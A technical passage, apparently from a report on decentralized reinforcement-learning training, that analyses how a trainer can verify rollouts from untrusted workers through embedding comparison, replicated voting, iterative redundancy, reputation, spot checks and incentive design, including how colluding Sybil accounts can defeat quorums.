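Gaia, a network of people who run open models on their own computers, proposed a version of this test that needs no trusted copy of the model. Yuan, Campoy and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, describe how validators would ask every machine in a group the same questions and look for machines whose answers differ from the rest. The method works in four steps:

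1. A validator asks each machine the same question several times.
2. A separate model turns every answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The validator averages the embeddings from each machine to find the centre of its answers.
4. It flags a machine whose centre is far from the others, relative to how much the answers vary.

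At the end of each 12-hour period, the network combines the validators' reports. A flagged machine can lose its rewards, its place in the group or, if the network classifies it as malicious, the deposit it paid to join.

Yuan, Campoy and colleagues tried this on three models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. They asked each model 20 factual questions, 25 times each, for a total of 1,500 answers. The average distance was 0.16 between the two Gemma models' centres and 0.31 between either Gemma model's centre and Llama's. They report that these distances are 32 to 65 times the largest scatter within one model's answers.

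Comparing the distance between centres with the scatter makes the clusters look much further apart than they are. The distance combines the differences in all 1,536 numbers, while the scatter is an average for one number. Over all the numbers, the scatter is about 39 times larger (the square root of 1,536). The published ratios imply a scatter of 0.0048, though the text gives 0.0062. With the smaller figure, a typical answer was about 0.19 from its own model's centre, slightly more than the distance between the two Gemma centres. Averaging 25 answers reduces this to about 0.04, so the method could still tell the three models apart, but by a much smaller margin.

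The test conditions were also easy. Questions such as "Who wrote 'Romeo and Juliet'?" have one short answer, so a model's answers are nearly identical and form a tight cluster. Reasoning problems have many valid solutions, which would spread the clusters out. The models also came from two companies whose models differ in style. The Shakespeare question produced the largest gap between two models, although both presumably knew the answer.

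A dishonest worker in a training run is more likely to use a quantized copy of the policy or a checkpoint from a few steps earlier, whose style would be almost the same as the current policy's. Yuan, Campoy and colleagues didn't test either case. They say more research is needed on how hardware and small model updates affect the results, and that models from one family may be harder to distinguish. The method probably can't verify a single rollout, because a correct solution and a copy with one wrong sign would have very similar embeddings.

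### Comparing answers and rewards

The trainer could ignore the wording and compare only the rewards, but a reward of 0 or 1 contains at most one bit of information, and less if one result is more likely than the other. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, the reward contains only about half a bit.

Comparing rewards can favour a cheating worker over an honest one. Suppose two honest workers attempt a problem with different seeds, and each succeeds 90% of the time. They report the same reward 82% of the time, either because both succeed (81%) or because both fail (1%). A worker that does nothing and always reports success agrees with an honest worker 90% of the time.

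Texts with similar rewards can also differ greatly. In one of Gao and colleagues' comparisons, two versions of a model both failed almost all of the programming tasks, but one wrote plausible code with mistakes and the other wrote nonsense.

Final answers contain more information than rewards, but some are still easy to guess. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, sorted about 7,400 school-level maths problems by the form of their answers. In 56% of them, the answer belonged to a limited set, such as whole numbers within a certain range. In 24%, it was a whole number from −10 to 10, so a random guess from that range would be right about once in 21 tries.

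A trainer might also try to form a quorum from independent attempts by accepting the most common answer and discarding the rest. This resembles self-consistency, which means asking a model the same question many times and taking the most common answer. It often helps on average, but not reliably on hard problems. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) gave 198 graduate-level science questions to two small models, 64 times each. Voting raised overall accuracy by three or four percentage points, but it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. When the attempts agreed most strongly, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for the first model and 28.6% for the second.

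A better selection rule can't fully solve this. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) found that methods for choosing among sampled answers are limited by cases where none of the samples is correct.

Voting is especially damaging in training because it removes rare successes. Suppose 16 workers attempt the same hard problem, and one solves it while the other 15 make the same mistake. A vote rejects the correct rollout, and the policy learns nothing from the 15 failures that remain.

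Without the vote, the lone success would have had a large effect. With rewards that are either right or wrong, GRPO's formula simplifies to:

advantage of a correct rollout = √(number of wrong rollouts / number of correct rollouts)

A lone success among 16 rollouts therefore has an advantage of √15, or 3.87, compared with 1 for each success when half the group succeeds. The group with one success still gives a weaker signal than the balanced one. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) and *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) both put the peak signal at a 50% success rate. The absolute values of the 16 advantages add up to 7.7 for the group with one success and 16 for the balanced group. But the lone success accounts for half of that 7.7, so losing it removes far more signal than losing an average rollout.

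A lone success is the most damaging result to fake because it carries a large weight. It may also be a lucky guess, especially on multiple-choice questions, as Wang and colleagues warn. The trainer should therefore check a lone success more carefully, for example by replaying it with its seed, rather than treat other workers' failures as evidence against it.

### Running the grader twice

Exact comparison works much better for the grader than for the policy. A program that compares an answer with the known solution, or runs fixed tests on submitted code, should return the same reward for the same text on any machine. It usually needs only an ordinary processor, so repeating it takes little compute compared with generating the rollout. The trainer can have several workers grade the same finished text, or grade it itself, and require identical results.

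Cross-checking would have prevented INTELLECT-2's workers from claiming false rewards. Worker A generates the rollout, and workers B and C grade it without seeing the reward A claimed. If A claimed 1 but B and C both report 0, the trainer uses 0 and has strong evidence against A.

Workers that run graders need to return more than the reward, because they could guess the reward without doing the grading. For code, they could return every test result and a hash of the program's output, which follows Anderson's advice to BOINC projects. For maths, grading may take so little compute that the trainer should do it itself.

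The trainer has to repair or remove unreliable tests before it can require graders' results to match exactly. If the grader is a language model, its output can vary with rounding, as the policy's can, so the trainer would have to allow a tolerance when comparing its tokens or scores.

A correct reward shows nothing about where the text came from. If a worker copies the solution from a website, or plants a phrase in an honest answer, every copy of the grader will give it full marks. A trainer that can't get exact matches therefore needs to check both the tokens and the reward. The three kinds of comparison have these requirements and limits:

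| Comparison | Samples needed | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens under a shared seed | One rollout of 300 to 1,000 tokens for 4-bit weights or a wrong seed; up to 10,000 tokens for an 8-bit cache | A different or quantized model, altered text, and choosing the best of several attempts | Small changes when honest machines vary widely; short rollouts with subtle faults; false rewards |
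| Many answers without a shared seed | About 250 answers from each worker in Gao and colleagues' test; 25 answers per question in Gaia's | A worker that regularly uses another model, and often one that uses quantized weights | Individual bad rollouts; rare cheating; probably a slightly old checkpoint |
| Rewards, by running the grader again | One rollout, graded at least twice | False rewards and faulty grading machines | Copied or altered text that earns its reward; errors in the grader itself |

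## How many replicas are needed and what they cost

Matching results can still be false, because the workers that returned them may all have cheated. Each extra replica makes this less likely but uses more compute. The right number of replicas depends on how often workers return false results, whether those false results match, and how often honest results match.

### The error of a vote

Suppose a fraction *f* of all results is false and the trainer picks workers at random, so each replica is false with probability *f*, independently of the others. Suppose also that all false replicas of a task are identical, which is the worst case because they all count toward the same quorum.

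With three replicas, a majority vote accepts a false result if all three are false or exactly two are:

error = *f*³ + 3*f*²(1 − *f*)

If 10% of results are false, this is 0.001 + 0.027, or 2.8%. A majority of five goes wrong when three or more replicas are false:

error = *f*⁵ + 5*f*⁴(1 − *f*) + 10*f*³(1 − *f*)²

With five replicas of each rollout, 0.9% of the rollouts in a batch would be false. A batch of 4,096 would contain about 410 false rollouts with no replicas, 115 with three replicas of each and 35 with five.

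Voting works much less well when cheating is common. If 25% of results are false, a majority of three is wrong 15.6% of the time. At 50%, adding replicas doesn't help, and above 50% it makes the outcome worse.

Whether false results match depends partly on what the trainer compares. *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation* (Brun, Edwards and colleagues, 2011) contrasts asking whether 2² equals 4 with asking what 2² equals. Every wrong answer to the first question is "no", but wrong answers to the second can all differ. A reward of 0 or 1 is like the first question, and an 812-token answer is more like the second. If no two false replicas ever matched, a quorum of two would never accept a false result, and the trainer would need 2.22 copies on average to collect two honest results.

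Even when answers are long, two cheats might return the same false text without coordinating, if both quantize the policy with the same popular tool and run it with the task's sampling seed.

### Stopping when the vote is settled

If the first two of three replicas match, the third can't change the outcome, so the trainer can send out two and request a third only when they differ. Brun and colleagues call this progressive redundancy, and SETI@home settled on the same rule before it adopted adaptive replication.

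With 10% false results, the first two replicas match 82% of the time (81% because both are honest and 1% because both are false). The other 18% of tasks need a third replica, so the average is 2.18 replicas per task. The error is still 2.8%, because the trainer accepts the same results as it would with a full vote of three. With a majority vote of five, stopping once three results match cuts the average from 5 replicas to 3.32.

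### Asking until one answer leads

Iterative redundancy, which Brun and colleagues proposed in the same paper, replaces the fixed quorum with a required lead, *d*:

1. The trainer sends the task to *d* workers.
2. If all their results match, it accepts the result.
3. If not, it works out how far the most common result is ahead, and sends out just enough replicas to bring the lead up to *d* if they all agree with that result.
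4. It repeats step 3 until one result leads by *d*.

With *d* = 3 and a first round that splits 2–1, the lead is 1, so the trainer requests two more replicas. If both match the majority, the count is 4–1 and the task is finished.

To see how reliable a lead is, suppose *a* replicas give one result and *b* give another. If the first result is right, the probability of this split is proportional to (1 − *f*)^*a* × *f*^*b*. If the second is right, *a* and *b* change places. Dividing one by the other gives the odds in favour of the first result:

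odds = ((1 − *f*) / *f*)^(*a* − *b*)

The odds that the leading result is correct depend only on the difference between the vote counts *a* and *b*. If 10% of results are false, each additional vote in the lead multiplies those odds by 9. A two-vote lead gives odds of 81 to 1, or a 1.2% chance of error, and a three-vote lead gives 729 to 1, or 0.14%.

By this formula, a vote of 106 to 100 is as convincing as a vote of 6 to 0. Brun and colleagues defend this on the grounds that once the split has happened, it no longer matters how unlikely it was. But this assumes that *f* is fixed. A 106–100 split would be good evidence that the workers were much less reliable than assumed, or that the task was faulty. The trainer should give up on the task long before then, as BOINC does when a job has had too many successful results without agreement.

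When the trainer requires a lead of two, the first pair of replicas matches 82% of the time. Otherwise the score is 1–1, and the trainer starts again with a new pair. On average it needs 1/0.82 ≈ 1.22 pairs, or 2.44 replicas.

For larger leads, each replica moves the honest result one vote forward 90% of the time and one vote back 10% of the time, an average gain of 0.8 votes. A lead of three therefore takes about 3/0.8 = 3.75 replicas on average. The exact figure is 3.74, because a few tasks end with the false result ahead. This compares well with stopping at three matching results, which takes 3.32 replicas but errs about six times as often.

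Brun and colleagues tested the method with a modified version of BOINC on 200 machines of PlanetLab, a worldwide research network. The machines checked whether particular settings of 22 yes-or-no variables satisfied a logical formula. The researchers made them return the wrong answer 30% of the time, and the machines' own faults reduced their reliability to between 64% and 67%. Because every task had a yes-or-no answer, all the wrong answers to a task matched. Iterative redundancy gave more reliable results than either kind of majority vote for the same number of copies.

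Many copies were needed because the machines were unreliable. When each machine is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among 19 copies is right about 97% of the time. Stopping the vote once one answer has a majority reduces this to 14.2 copies on average. Iterative redundancy, which stops when one answer leads by four votes, uses 9.4. In simulations, its saving over a full majority vote was largest, at a factor of 2.8, when about 86% of results were correct.

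Iterative redundancy also copes better when the share of false results changes during a run. *Self-Adapting Reliability in Distributed Software Systems* (Brun, Bang and colleagues, 2015) simulated workers whose reliability rose and fell. When workers got worse, the full majority vote used the same number of copies and became less accurate, while iterative redundancy requested more copies and stayed fairly accurate. Its accuracy still depends on *f*. With 25% false results, a lead of three uses 5.6 copies on average and errs 3.6% of the time, compared with 10.4% for a majority vote of five.

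### Waiting for more copies or dropping the task

Rules that request copies in stages take longer. In Brun and colleagues' simulations, iterative redundancy took 1.4 to 2.8 times as long to finish a task as sending out every copy at once. They don't consider this a problem for volunteer projects, whose machines can work on other tasks in the meantime. The delay matters more in training because rollouts go stale.

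When two replicas differ, a trainer can drop both and assign a different task to two new workers, because it mostly needs enough good rollouts and can replace one with another. Many scientific projects can't do this. SETI@home, for example, needs a result for each particular recording.

Dropping a disputed task and iterative redundancy at a lead of two both use 2.44 copies per accepted rollout and have a 1.2% error rate, because iterative redundancy also starts again from zero after a 1–1 split. Dropping the task avoids waiting for a tiebreaker, but it introduces a bias if some answers cause more disputes than others, as long ones probably do. For leads of three or more, dropping a disputed task wastes the votes already collected. Requiring three copies to all match takes 4.11 copies per accepted rollout, compared with 3.74 for iterative redundancy at a lead of three.

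### Counting a worker's record as evidence

All of these rules treat every worker alike. A trainer that has received many correct results from a worker could reasonably require less confirmation of that worker's next result.

Sarmenta's credibility-based fault tolerance, devised for volunteer computing, combines voting with spot checks. The method assumes that at most a fraction *f* of workers is dishonest. The server occasionally gives a worker a task with a known answer and bans any worker that gets one wrong. It estimates how likely each result is to be correct from the checks its worker has passed and the results that match it. If the estimate is below a chosen threshold, the server requests another copy.

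The value of passing checks follows from how a cheat would try to survive them. Suppose a dishonest worker falsifies a fraction *s* of its results. The chance that it passes *k* checks and then returns a false result is *s*(1 − *s*)^*k*. The worst choice of *s*, from the server's point of view, is 1/(*k* + 1), and even then the chance is at most 1/(*ek*), where *e* is about 2.718. For a worker that has passed *k* checks, this gives:

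chance that its next result is false ≤ *f* / (1 − *f*) × 1 / (*ek*)

If 10% of workers are dishonest, a result from a worker that has passed five checks has at most a 0.8% chance of being wrong. The chance falls to at most 0.4% after ten checks. Suppose the server accepts results that are at least 99% likely to be correct. Two matching results from new workers are only 98.8% likely to be correct, so the server needs a third. A result from a worker that has passed five checks is at least 99.2% likely to be correct, so it needs no replica.

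In a run with 512 workers and 4,096 rollouts per step, each worker does about eight tasks per step. If the trainer checked one task in ten, a new worker would need about six steps to pass five checks. After that, the main overhead would be the 10% of the worker's work that the trainer uses for checks.

Brun and colleagues object that malicious workers can earn credibility and then abuse it, or change their identity after losing it. The calculation above covers only workers that cheat at a steady rate, not those that choose when to cheat.

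Reputation can also determine how many workers get the same task. In 2007, Sonnek, Chandra and Weissman, in *Adaptive Reputation-Based Scheduling on Unreliable Distributed Infrastructures*, rated each worker by its record:

rating = (correct results + 1) / (tasks attempted + 2)

A new worker is rated 50%, and one with 18 correct results out of 18 is rated 95%. The server uses these ratings to calculate how likely a group's majority is to be correct, and makes the group no larger than necessary. The majority would be correct 99.3% of the time with three workers rated 95%, and 87.4% of the time with seven workers rated 70%.

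In simulations with 100 workers, the two best grouping methods completed 25% to 250% more tasks than fixed groups of seven, depending on how reliable the workers were. One grouped the most reliable workers together, and its success rate varied a lot. The other searched for the smallest group that just met the target, and its success rate matched or exceeded the fixed groups' rate in most cases.

Sonnek and colleagues assumed that workers act independently and almost never return the same wrong result. A training run that pays for rollouts can't rely on that assumption. Grouping by reputation also makes it easier for workers to guess their partners, which undermines random assignment.

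Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2018), in *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing*, tried to change how workers behave as well as estimate their reliability. They distinguished workers that are always honest, workers that always lie, and workers that do whatever earns them the most. Their server audits some results and uses rewards and optional penalties to make honesty the better choice for the third group, while reputation limits the influence of the liars. In several realistic simulations, their own reputation rule, in which reputation changes more sharply, performed better than rules modelled on BOINC's old and new versions.

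### From copies to compute

Replicas multiply the cost of generating rollouts, but the trainer still updates the policy only once per batch. Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation in INTELLECT-2 used on average 4.5 times as much compute as training. If training uses 1 unit, generation uses 4.5 and the run uses 5.5. With *R* copies of each rollout, the total becomes:

total compute, relative to no replication = (1 + 4.5*R*) / 5.5

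Running every rollout twice multiplies total compute by about 1.8, and running it three times by about 2.6. Using the rounder generation-to-training ratio of 4 to 1 barely changes either figure. Jaghouar and colleagues expect generation to take a growing share of compute, because harder tasks produce fewer successes to learn from. At a ratio of 10 to 1, running every rollout twice would multiply the total by 1.9.

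The following figures assume that 10% of results are false, that false results match each other, and that honest results always match:

| Rule | False rollouts accepted | Average copies | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replication | 10% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 3 | 2.6 |
| First two that match | 2.8% | 2.18 | 2.0 |
| Lead of two | 1.2% | 2.44 | 2.2 |
| Majority of five | 0.9% | 5 | 4.3 |
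| First three that match | 0.9% | 3.32 | 2.9 |
| Lead of three | 0.14% | 3.74 | 3.2 |

Accepting a result once it leads by two votes looks like the best tradeoff. It uses about 10% more compute than stopping at the first two matching results, and accepts fewer than half as many false rollouts.

The total understates the extra load that replication puts on the workers. If every task runs twice, the run needs twice as many workers to keep the same pace. INTELLECT-2's workers took about as long to fill a batch as the trainer took to process one. Running every task twice on the same pool would roughly double the time to fill a batch and leave the training cluster idle about half the time.

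A trainer can save some compute by generating one copy of each rollout first and replicating only those it might use. INTELLECT-2, for example, discarded groups whose rewards were all equal. If 30% of groups are like this and the trainer discards them before requesting second copies, duplication multiplies total compute by about 1.6 instead of 1.8.

Requesting the second copies later takes more time and lets a cheating worker hide a correct answer. If only one answer in a group is correct and the worker reports it as a failure, the rewards are all 0, and the trainer discards the group without checking it.

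### Replicating one rollout in ten

The trainer can send a second copy of only a random 10% of tasks and request a third when the two results differ. This adds about 10% to the total compute. If the trainer does nothing else, 9.3% of accepted rollouts are still false, because 90% of tasks have no replica.

Partial replication is useful because it identifies cheating workers, so the trainer can refuse their later results. A batch of 4,096 rollouts with 10% replicated contains about 4,506 copies, before any tiebreakers. About 820 of these are in pairs, because each replicated task goes to two workers. Any one copy therefore has an 18% chance of being in a pair and a 16% chance of being paired with an honest one.

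About one in six false results is thus contradicted. If workers can't tell which tasks have replicas, a cheating worker gets an average of five false results into training before its first contradiction, whether it cheats constantly or occasionally. If 51 of 512 workers cheated and the trainer removed each one at its first contradiction, about 260 false rollouts would get through in the whole run, compared with 410 in every step without replicas.

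This works only if removed workers stay out. A cheating worker that can rejoin under a new name gets another five false results accepted each time.

The trainer also has to avoid removing the wrong worker. About 74 of the 410 replicated tasks in a batch would produce one true and one false copy, and the third worker would be a cheat in about seven of those. In the worst case, the cheat's answer would match the false copy, and the two would outvote the honest worker. One lost vote is therefore enough reason to drop a rollout, but not to ban a worker. Before a ban, the trainer could require a lead of three votes on the disputed task, or several lost votes on different tasks. This higher standard would add little computation, because each dispute involves few extra copies.

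### When honest copies don't match

The calculations so far assume that honest replicas always match. In practice they may not, in which case the trainer pays for more copies and a larger share of the rollouts it accepts is false.

Let *h* be the chance that two honest copies match. The trainer sends out pairs and drops those that differ. A pair passes if both copies are honest and match, or if both are false:

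chance of passing = (1 − *f*)² × *h* + *f*²

The number of copies per accepted rollout is 2 divided by this chance, and the share of accepted rollouts that are false is *f*² divided by it. With 10% false results:

| Chance that two honest copies match | Copies per accepted rollout | False rollouts accepted | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 | 1.2% | 2.2 |
| 95% | 2.6 | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| 41% | 5.8 | 2.9% | 5.0 |
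| 7.7% | 27.6 | 13.8% | 22.8 |

The 41% is the earlier estimate for two 300-token answers when batch size changes 0.3% of tokens. The 7.7% is the highest value consistent with Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman.

In the last row, 13.8% of the rollouts the quorum accepts are false, compared with 10% if the trainer accepted single copies unchecked. False copies always match each other in this model, so requiring a match removes mostly honest work. The quorum does worse than no check whenever *h* is below *f* / (1 − *f*), which is 11% here.

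Reproducible software is therefore worth a considerable slowdown if the trainer replicates everything. Suppose it raises the match rate from 41% to 100% and makes generation take 1.1 times as long, which is within the range that Xin and colleagues measured. The total then falls from 5.0 to 2.4. Even if generation takes 2.1 times as long, as in Thinking Machines Lab's slowest test, the total falls to 4.4.

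When the trainer replicates only 10% of rollouts, workers still have to use the reproducible software for all of them. If that software makes generation take 1.1 times as long, total compute is 1.2 times the baseline. If generation takes 2.1 times as long, the total is 2.1 times the baseline, and nearly all of the increase comes from the slower software. A trainer with only slow reproducible software would do better to accept small differences between tokens.

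### Duplication in pre-training

Duplication adds more compute in pre-training, where a model learns from existing text, because untrusted machines do the training itself. *SENTINEL* covers models too large for one machine, so each worker holds a few layers and passes its results to the next workers. The earlier example with 320 machines therefore uses twice the compute for the same training. Duplication would multiply INTELLECT-2's compute by 1.8, because the trusted cluster's share of the work needs no copy. In both cases, half of the outside workers' work is repetition.

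Pre-training also gains less from partial replication. According to *SENTINEL*, random checks fail there because some attacks damage the model within a few steps. A false number goes straight into the next worker's calculations. In reinforcement learning, the trainer can compare stored rollouts and drop a false one before the policy learns from it.

*SENTINEL* avoids duplicating work by placing trusted machines between the workers. These machines compare each worker's output with a running average of recent outputs at that stage and flag workers whose output is too far from it. In a test with 128 workers and a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 37.5% of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious and used a mixture of attacks. The check caught 92% of them, but 16% of the workers it flagged were honest. The final loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, was 3.831, compared with 3.821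 in a run without attacks.

The check missed some attacks completely, such as reversing the sign of the gradients that workers send back, which raised the loss to 3.893. It also needs a warm-up with only honest workers to learn what normal numbers look like, which took 1,000 steps in these tests.

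## How colluding workers defeat a quorum

The error rates in the previous section assume that replicas are independent, meaning that one false replica doesn't make another more likely. This assumption fails when workers coordinate, or when one person runs many worker accounts, which security researchers call Sybil identities. Below, a cartel means any set of accounts that agree on what to return, whether they have one owner or several.

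### How many tasks a cartel captures

Suppose a cartel holds a share *s* of the workers and the trainer assigns replicas at random. With two replicas per task, the cartel holds both with probability *s*². With three replicas and a quorum of two, it needs any two of them, which has the same probability as an error in a majority vote of three, with *s* in place of *f*. In a step with 4,096 tasks, it would capture the following numbers:

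| Cartel's share of workers | Both of two replicas | At least two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 1 | 3 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 10 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 41 | 115 | 4 |
| 20% | 164 | 426 | 33 |
| 30% | 369 | 885 | 111 |

The first row follows a rule from Szajda, Lawson and Owen's *Toward an Optimal Redundancy Strategy for Distributed Computations*. If each of *N* tasks has two copies, a cartel that controls 1/√*N* of the pool can expect to hold both copies of one task. For 4,096 tasks that share is 1 in 64, or eight accounts in a pool of 512. Holding back each task's second copy until the first has returned doesn't help, because the cartel's members can remember which tasks they have seen.

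Accounts are easy to get if registration is free. Szajda and colleagues point out that a dedicated person could obtain hundreds of SETI@home user names, and that the project sometimes registered more than 5,000 new names in a day. BOINC won't send two instances of a job to the same account, but a volunteer with two accounts could still receive both.

### Lying only on captured tasks

Members of a careful cartel tell each other their task IDs over a private channel. If enough of them hold the same task to satisfy the quorum, they agree on a false rollout and all return it. They do every other task honestly.

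With two replicas per task, such a cartel never disagrees with anyone. If it has 10% of the workers, it gets about 41 false rollouts into every batch while each of its accounts keeps a perfect record. Replicating only a tenth of the tasks has the same weakness, because the cartel receives both copies of about four replicated tasks per step and can lie about those without being contradicted.

With three replicas, the cartel holds all three in about four tasks. In the other 111, it holds two, so an honest worker returns the correct rollout and loses the vote two to one. A trainer that punishes mismatches would fine the honest worker. With 51 accounts in the cartel and 461 honest workers, each honest worker loses a vote about once every four steps, and cartel members never lose one.

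Any score based on agreement therefore ranks the cartel's members above the honest workers they cheat. BOINC's adaptive replication would reset the honest worker's success count to zero, while the cartel's accounts would qualify to have their results accepted without a second worker repeating the task. Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues (2016), in *Internet Computing*, observe that BOINC counts a worker as honest when its result agrees with the majority. In their scheme, a worker's reputation for truthfulness changes only after the server has computed the task itself.

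*Defeating Colluding Nodes in Desktop Grid Computing Platforms* (Silaghi, Araujo and colleagues, 2009) compares saboteurs who act alone with saboteurs who lie only when they can win the vote. It assumes that 3.5% of workers are saboteurs and that each has a 3.35% chance of starting an attack on any task, based on a measurement of the least reliable volunteer machines. By its formulas, a majority vote of three accepts about four false results in a million if the saboteurs act alone, and about 240 in a million if they collude.

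A small profit-seeking cartel gains only modestly from lying. If it controls a tenth of the workers and each task has three replicas, 19% of the replicas its members receive belong to captured tasks, so lying saves 19% of their compute. They could save about 10% while still returning correct rollouts, by generating each captured rollout once and submitting it from every account that holds the task. The trainer would then pay for confirmation that never took place. At a 30% share of the workers, 51% of the cartel's replicas belong to captured tasks, which makes lying much more tempting.

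### What enlarges the captured share

The table assumes that workers are assigned at random from one large pool. A cartel does better when either condition fails. If workers can predict the assignment, a cheat can register only the addresses that will receive the same task, as in the earlier example of grinding through addresses.

The cartel also benefits when honest workers are absent. Christoforou and colleagues cite a study of BOINC in which half of the workers were available less than 40% of the time. Suppose honest workers return 40% of their tasks in time, the cartel's accounts return all of theirs, and the trainer reissues tasks until it has three results. A cartel with 10% of the accounts supplies 22% of the results and captures about 500 tasks per step instead of 115.

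Pools of matched hardware are smaller than the whole run, and workers report their own hardware, so colluding workers can gather in one small pool. In a pool of 512 workers, 20 accounts can capture at most about 0.4% of the tasks, or 17 per step. If all 20 claim the same rare graphics card and only 30 honest workers own one, the colluding accounts make up 40% of that class and capture about 35% of its tasks. A class of 50 workers would get about 400 tasks per step, so they would capture about 140. Rare classes therefore need more checking than common ones.

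If the trainer hands out tasks to whoever asks for work, large operators can raise the share through computing power instead of extra accounts. Some SETI@home participants averaged more than 1,000 tasks a day from the start of the project, and the grail network's top worker also far outproduced a single graphics card. Suppose five operators provide nearly all of the compute, and the trainer sends the three replicas of each task to three different operators. No operator can then hold two replicas of a task, but two colluding operators will both receive replicas of the same task 30% of the time.

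### Honest workers with the same bug

Honest workers can also return matching wrong results. Suppose 80% of workers run a version of the inference software that garbles the same 1% of rollouts in the same way. In about 90% of tasks, at least two of the three workers run the faulty version, so the quorum accepts garbled versions of about 0.9% of all rollouts, or 37 per step. If machines made the same number of errors independently, fewer than one false rollout per step would pass.

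When two of the three workers run the faulty version, they outvote the third even though its rollout is correct, just as two colluding workers would outvote an honest one. The workers that had not yet installed the faulty update would be fined.

If a task specification names a single software version, as with BOINC's option of using one build for all replicas, there is no other version to compare against that might reveal a bug. Recomputing on the trainer's own cluster with the same software would reproduce the bug. It is better to rerun a small share of tasks on a different inference program and compare the tokens with a tolerance. In the *DiFR* experiments, Hugging Face's software and vLLM agreed closely enough for such a comparison to reveal a bug that garbles whole rollouts, but it could miss a subtle bug because a few tokens differ anyway.

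### Hiding how many copies exist

Random assignment limits how many tasks a cartel captures, but the cartel can still tell which ones. If every task has exactly two replicas, two members with the same task know that nobody else can contradict them. Varying the number of replicas per task removes that certainty.

Szajda, Lawson and Owen worked out how to vary it most efficiently. Their Balanced distribution fixes the chance, α, that a lie meets at least one honest copy, and gives a cartel the same odds however many copies it holds. For a run that wants at least two replicas of every task and α = 0.5, it would assign the tasks as follows:

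- 78% of tasks get two replicas.
- 18% get three.
- About 4% get four or more.

That takes 2.26 replicas per task on average, 13% more than sending out two replicas of each task. If the cartel holds a share *s* of the replicas, the chance of contradiction falls slightly, to 1 − (1 − α)^(1 − *s*), which is 46% for *s* = 0.1.

In a step with 4,096 tasks, a cartel with a tenth of the workers would hold two or more replicas of each of about 61 tasks. It could safely falsify around 33 of these, because no honest worker had a copy, but it couldn't tell which. If it falsified all 61, honest workers would contradict it on about 28. If it falsified them one at a time, it would get about one false rollout accepted, on average, before the first contradiction.

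The design requires the trainer to investigate every disagreement and find out who was right, rather than take a vote, which the cartel would often win two to one. The trainer must also protect the tasks with the most replicas, because a cartel that held every copy of one would know it could cheat undetected. Szajda and colleagues do this by adding a few tasks that the trainer has already computed, each with one more replica than the existing maximum. A computation with a million tasks and α = 0.75 needs only two of these added tasks.

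They also found that using the fewest possible copies saves little and can greatly weaken detection. For α = 0.5, with no minimum number of replicas, one scheme needed 1.347 copies per task, compared with 1.386 for the Balanced distribution. But against an adversary who controlled a fifth of all copies, its lowest detection rate was 0.2%, compared with 42.6% for the Balanced distribution. Their analysis assumes a malicious adversary who knows the scheme, so the detection rate holds whether or not the adversary is motivated by money.

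This is also a reason not to use a money-saving rule from the previous section, under which the trainer requests a third replica only if the first two differ. With that rule, no honest worker ever runs the 41 tasks whose first two replicas both went to the cartel, because the cartel's results match.

### Recomputing results on trusted machines

The trainer can also recompute some rollouts itself, including rollouts on which every replica agreed. If it recomputes a random 1% of a batch, or 41 rollouts, it has a 34% chance per step of catching colluding workers who falsify 41 rollouts. At 5%, or 205 rollouts, the chance rises to 88%. One failed check identifies every account that returned the false text.

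Sarmenta's spot checks, which give a single worker a task with a known answer, would not catch this cartel, because its members do a task honestly when no other member holds it. The credibility bound built on those checks fails for the same reason. To catch the cartel, the trainer has to recompute results after they come back, or send out tasks with known answers to the usual number of workers.

With three replicas, the trainer can use disputes to decide which rollouts to check. The cartel with a tenth of the workers causes 111 disputes per step, so the trainer would recompute about 2.7% of a batch to check them all. The cartel could then lie without being caught only when it held all three replicas, which happens in about four tasks per step. But the trainer would also have to recompute disputes caused by rounding, so the method suits runs whose software gives reproducible results.

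### When lying stops paying

Checks deter only if being caught costs something. Suppose a trainer pays *S* for each accepted replica, generating a rollout costs the worker *C*, and a worker caught lying forfeits the payment and a penalty *P*. The trainer checks each task with probability *q*. A group that holds *g* replicas of one task can generate the rollout once and return it *g* times, which earns *gS* − *C*. If it lies, it earns (1 − *q*)*gS* − *qgP* on average. Honesty pays better when:

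*q* > *C* / (*g* × (*S* + *P*))

Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro (2013), in *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion*, derive this condition for groups of any size, including groups of Sybil identities. They assume that every worker wants to maximize profit, that all cheating workers return the same false answer, and that the server doesn't know who belongs to which group.

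Larger groups are easier to deter, because lying saves the group only one computation but puts *g* payments and penalties at risk. The trainer therefore has to set *q* high enough to deter a worker acting alone, which also deters every larger group.

The scheme above pays every replica of an unchecked task. A quorum that pays only the majority needs more checking. If the rest of the group lies, an honest worker earns nothing unless a check happens, so going along with the lie is more attractive. For a lone worker the condition becomes *q* > (*S* + *C*) / (2*S* + *P*). If generating a rollout costs 1 and the trainer pays 1.2, these are the lowest check rates that make honesty pay:

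| Penalty per false result | Lone worker, all replicas paid | Pair of colluders, all replicas paid | Lone worker, only the majority paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 42% | 92% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 4.5% | 18% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro also show that an arbitrarily small chance of checking can be enough, but only for volunteers. They assume that volunteers compute at no cost, so *C* is 0 and any penalty makes honesty the better choice. Their best arrangement for volunteers sends the task to one worker and grants credit only if the worker passes a check. Paid workers do have costs, and the check rate they require can be large, as the first row of the table shows. If the trainer can choose only the number of workers, a single worker is again best, because extra copies cost money and the checks already make everyone honest. If it can choose the penalty,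 the best arrangement depends on the other costs.

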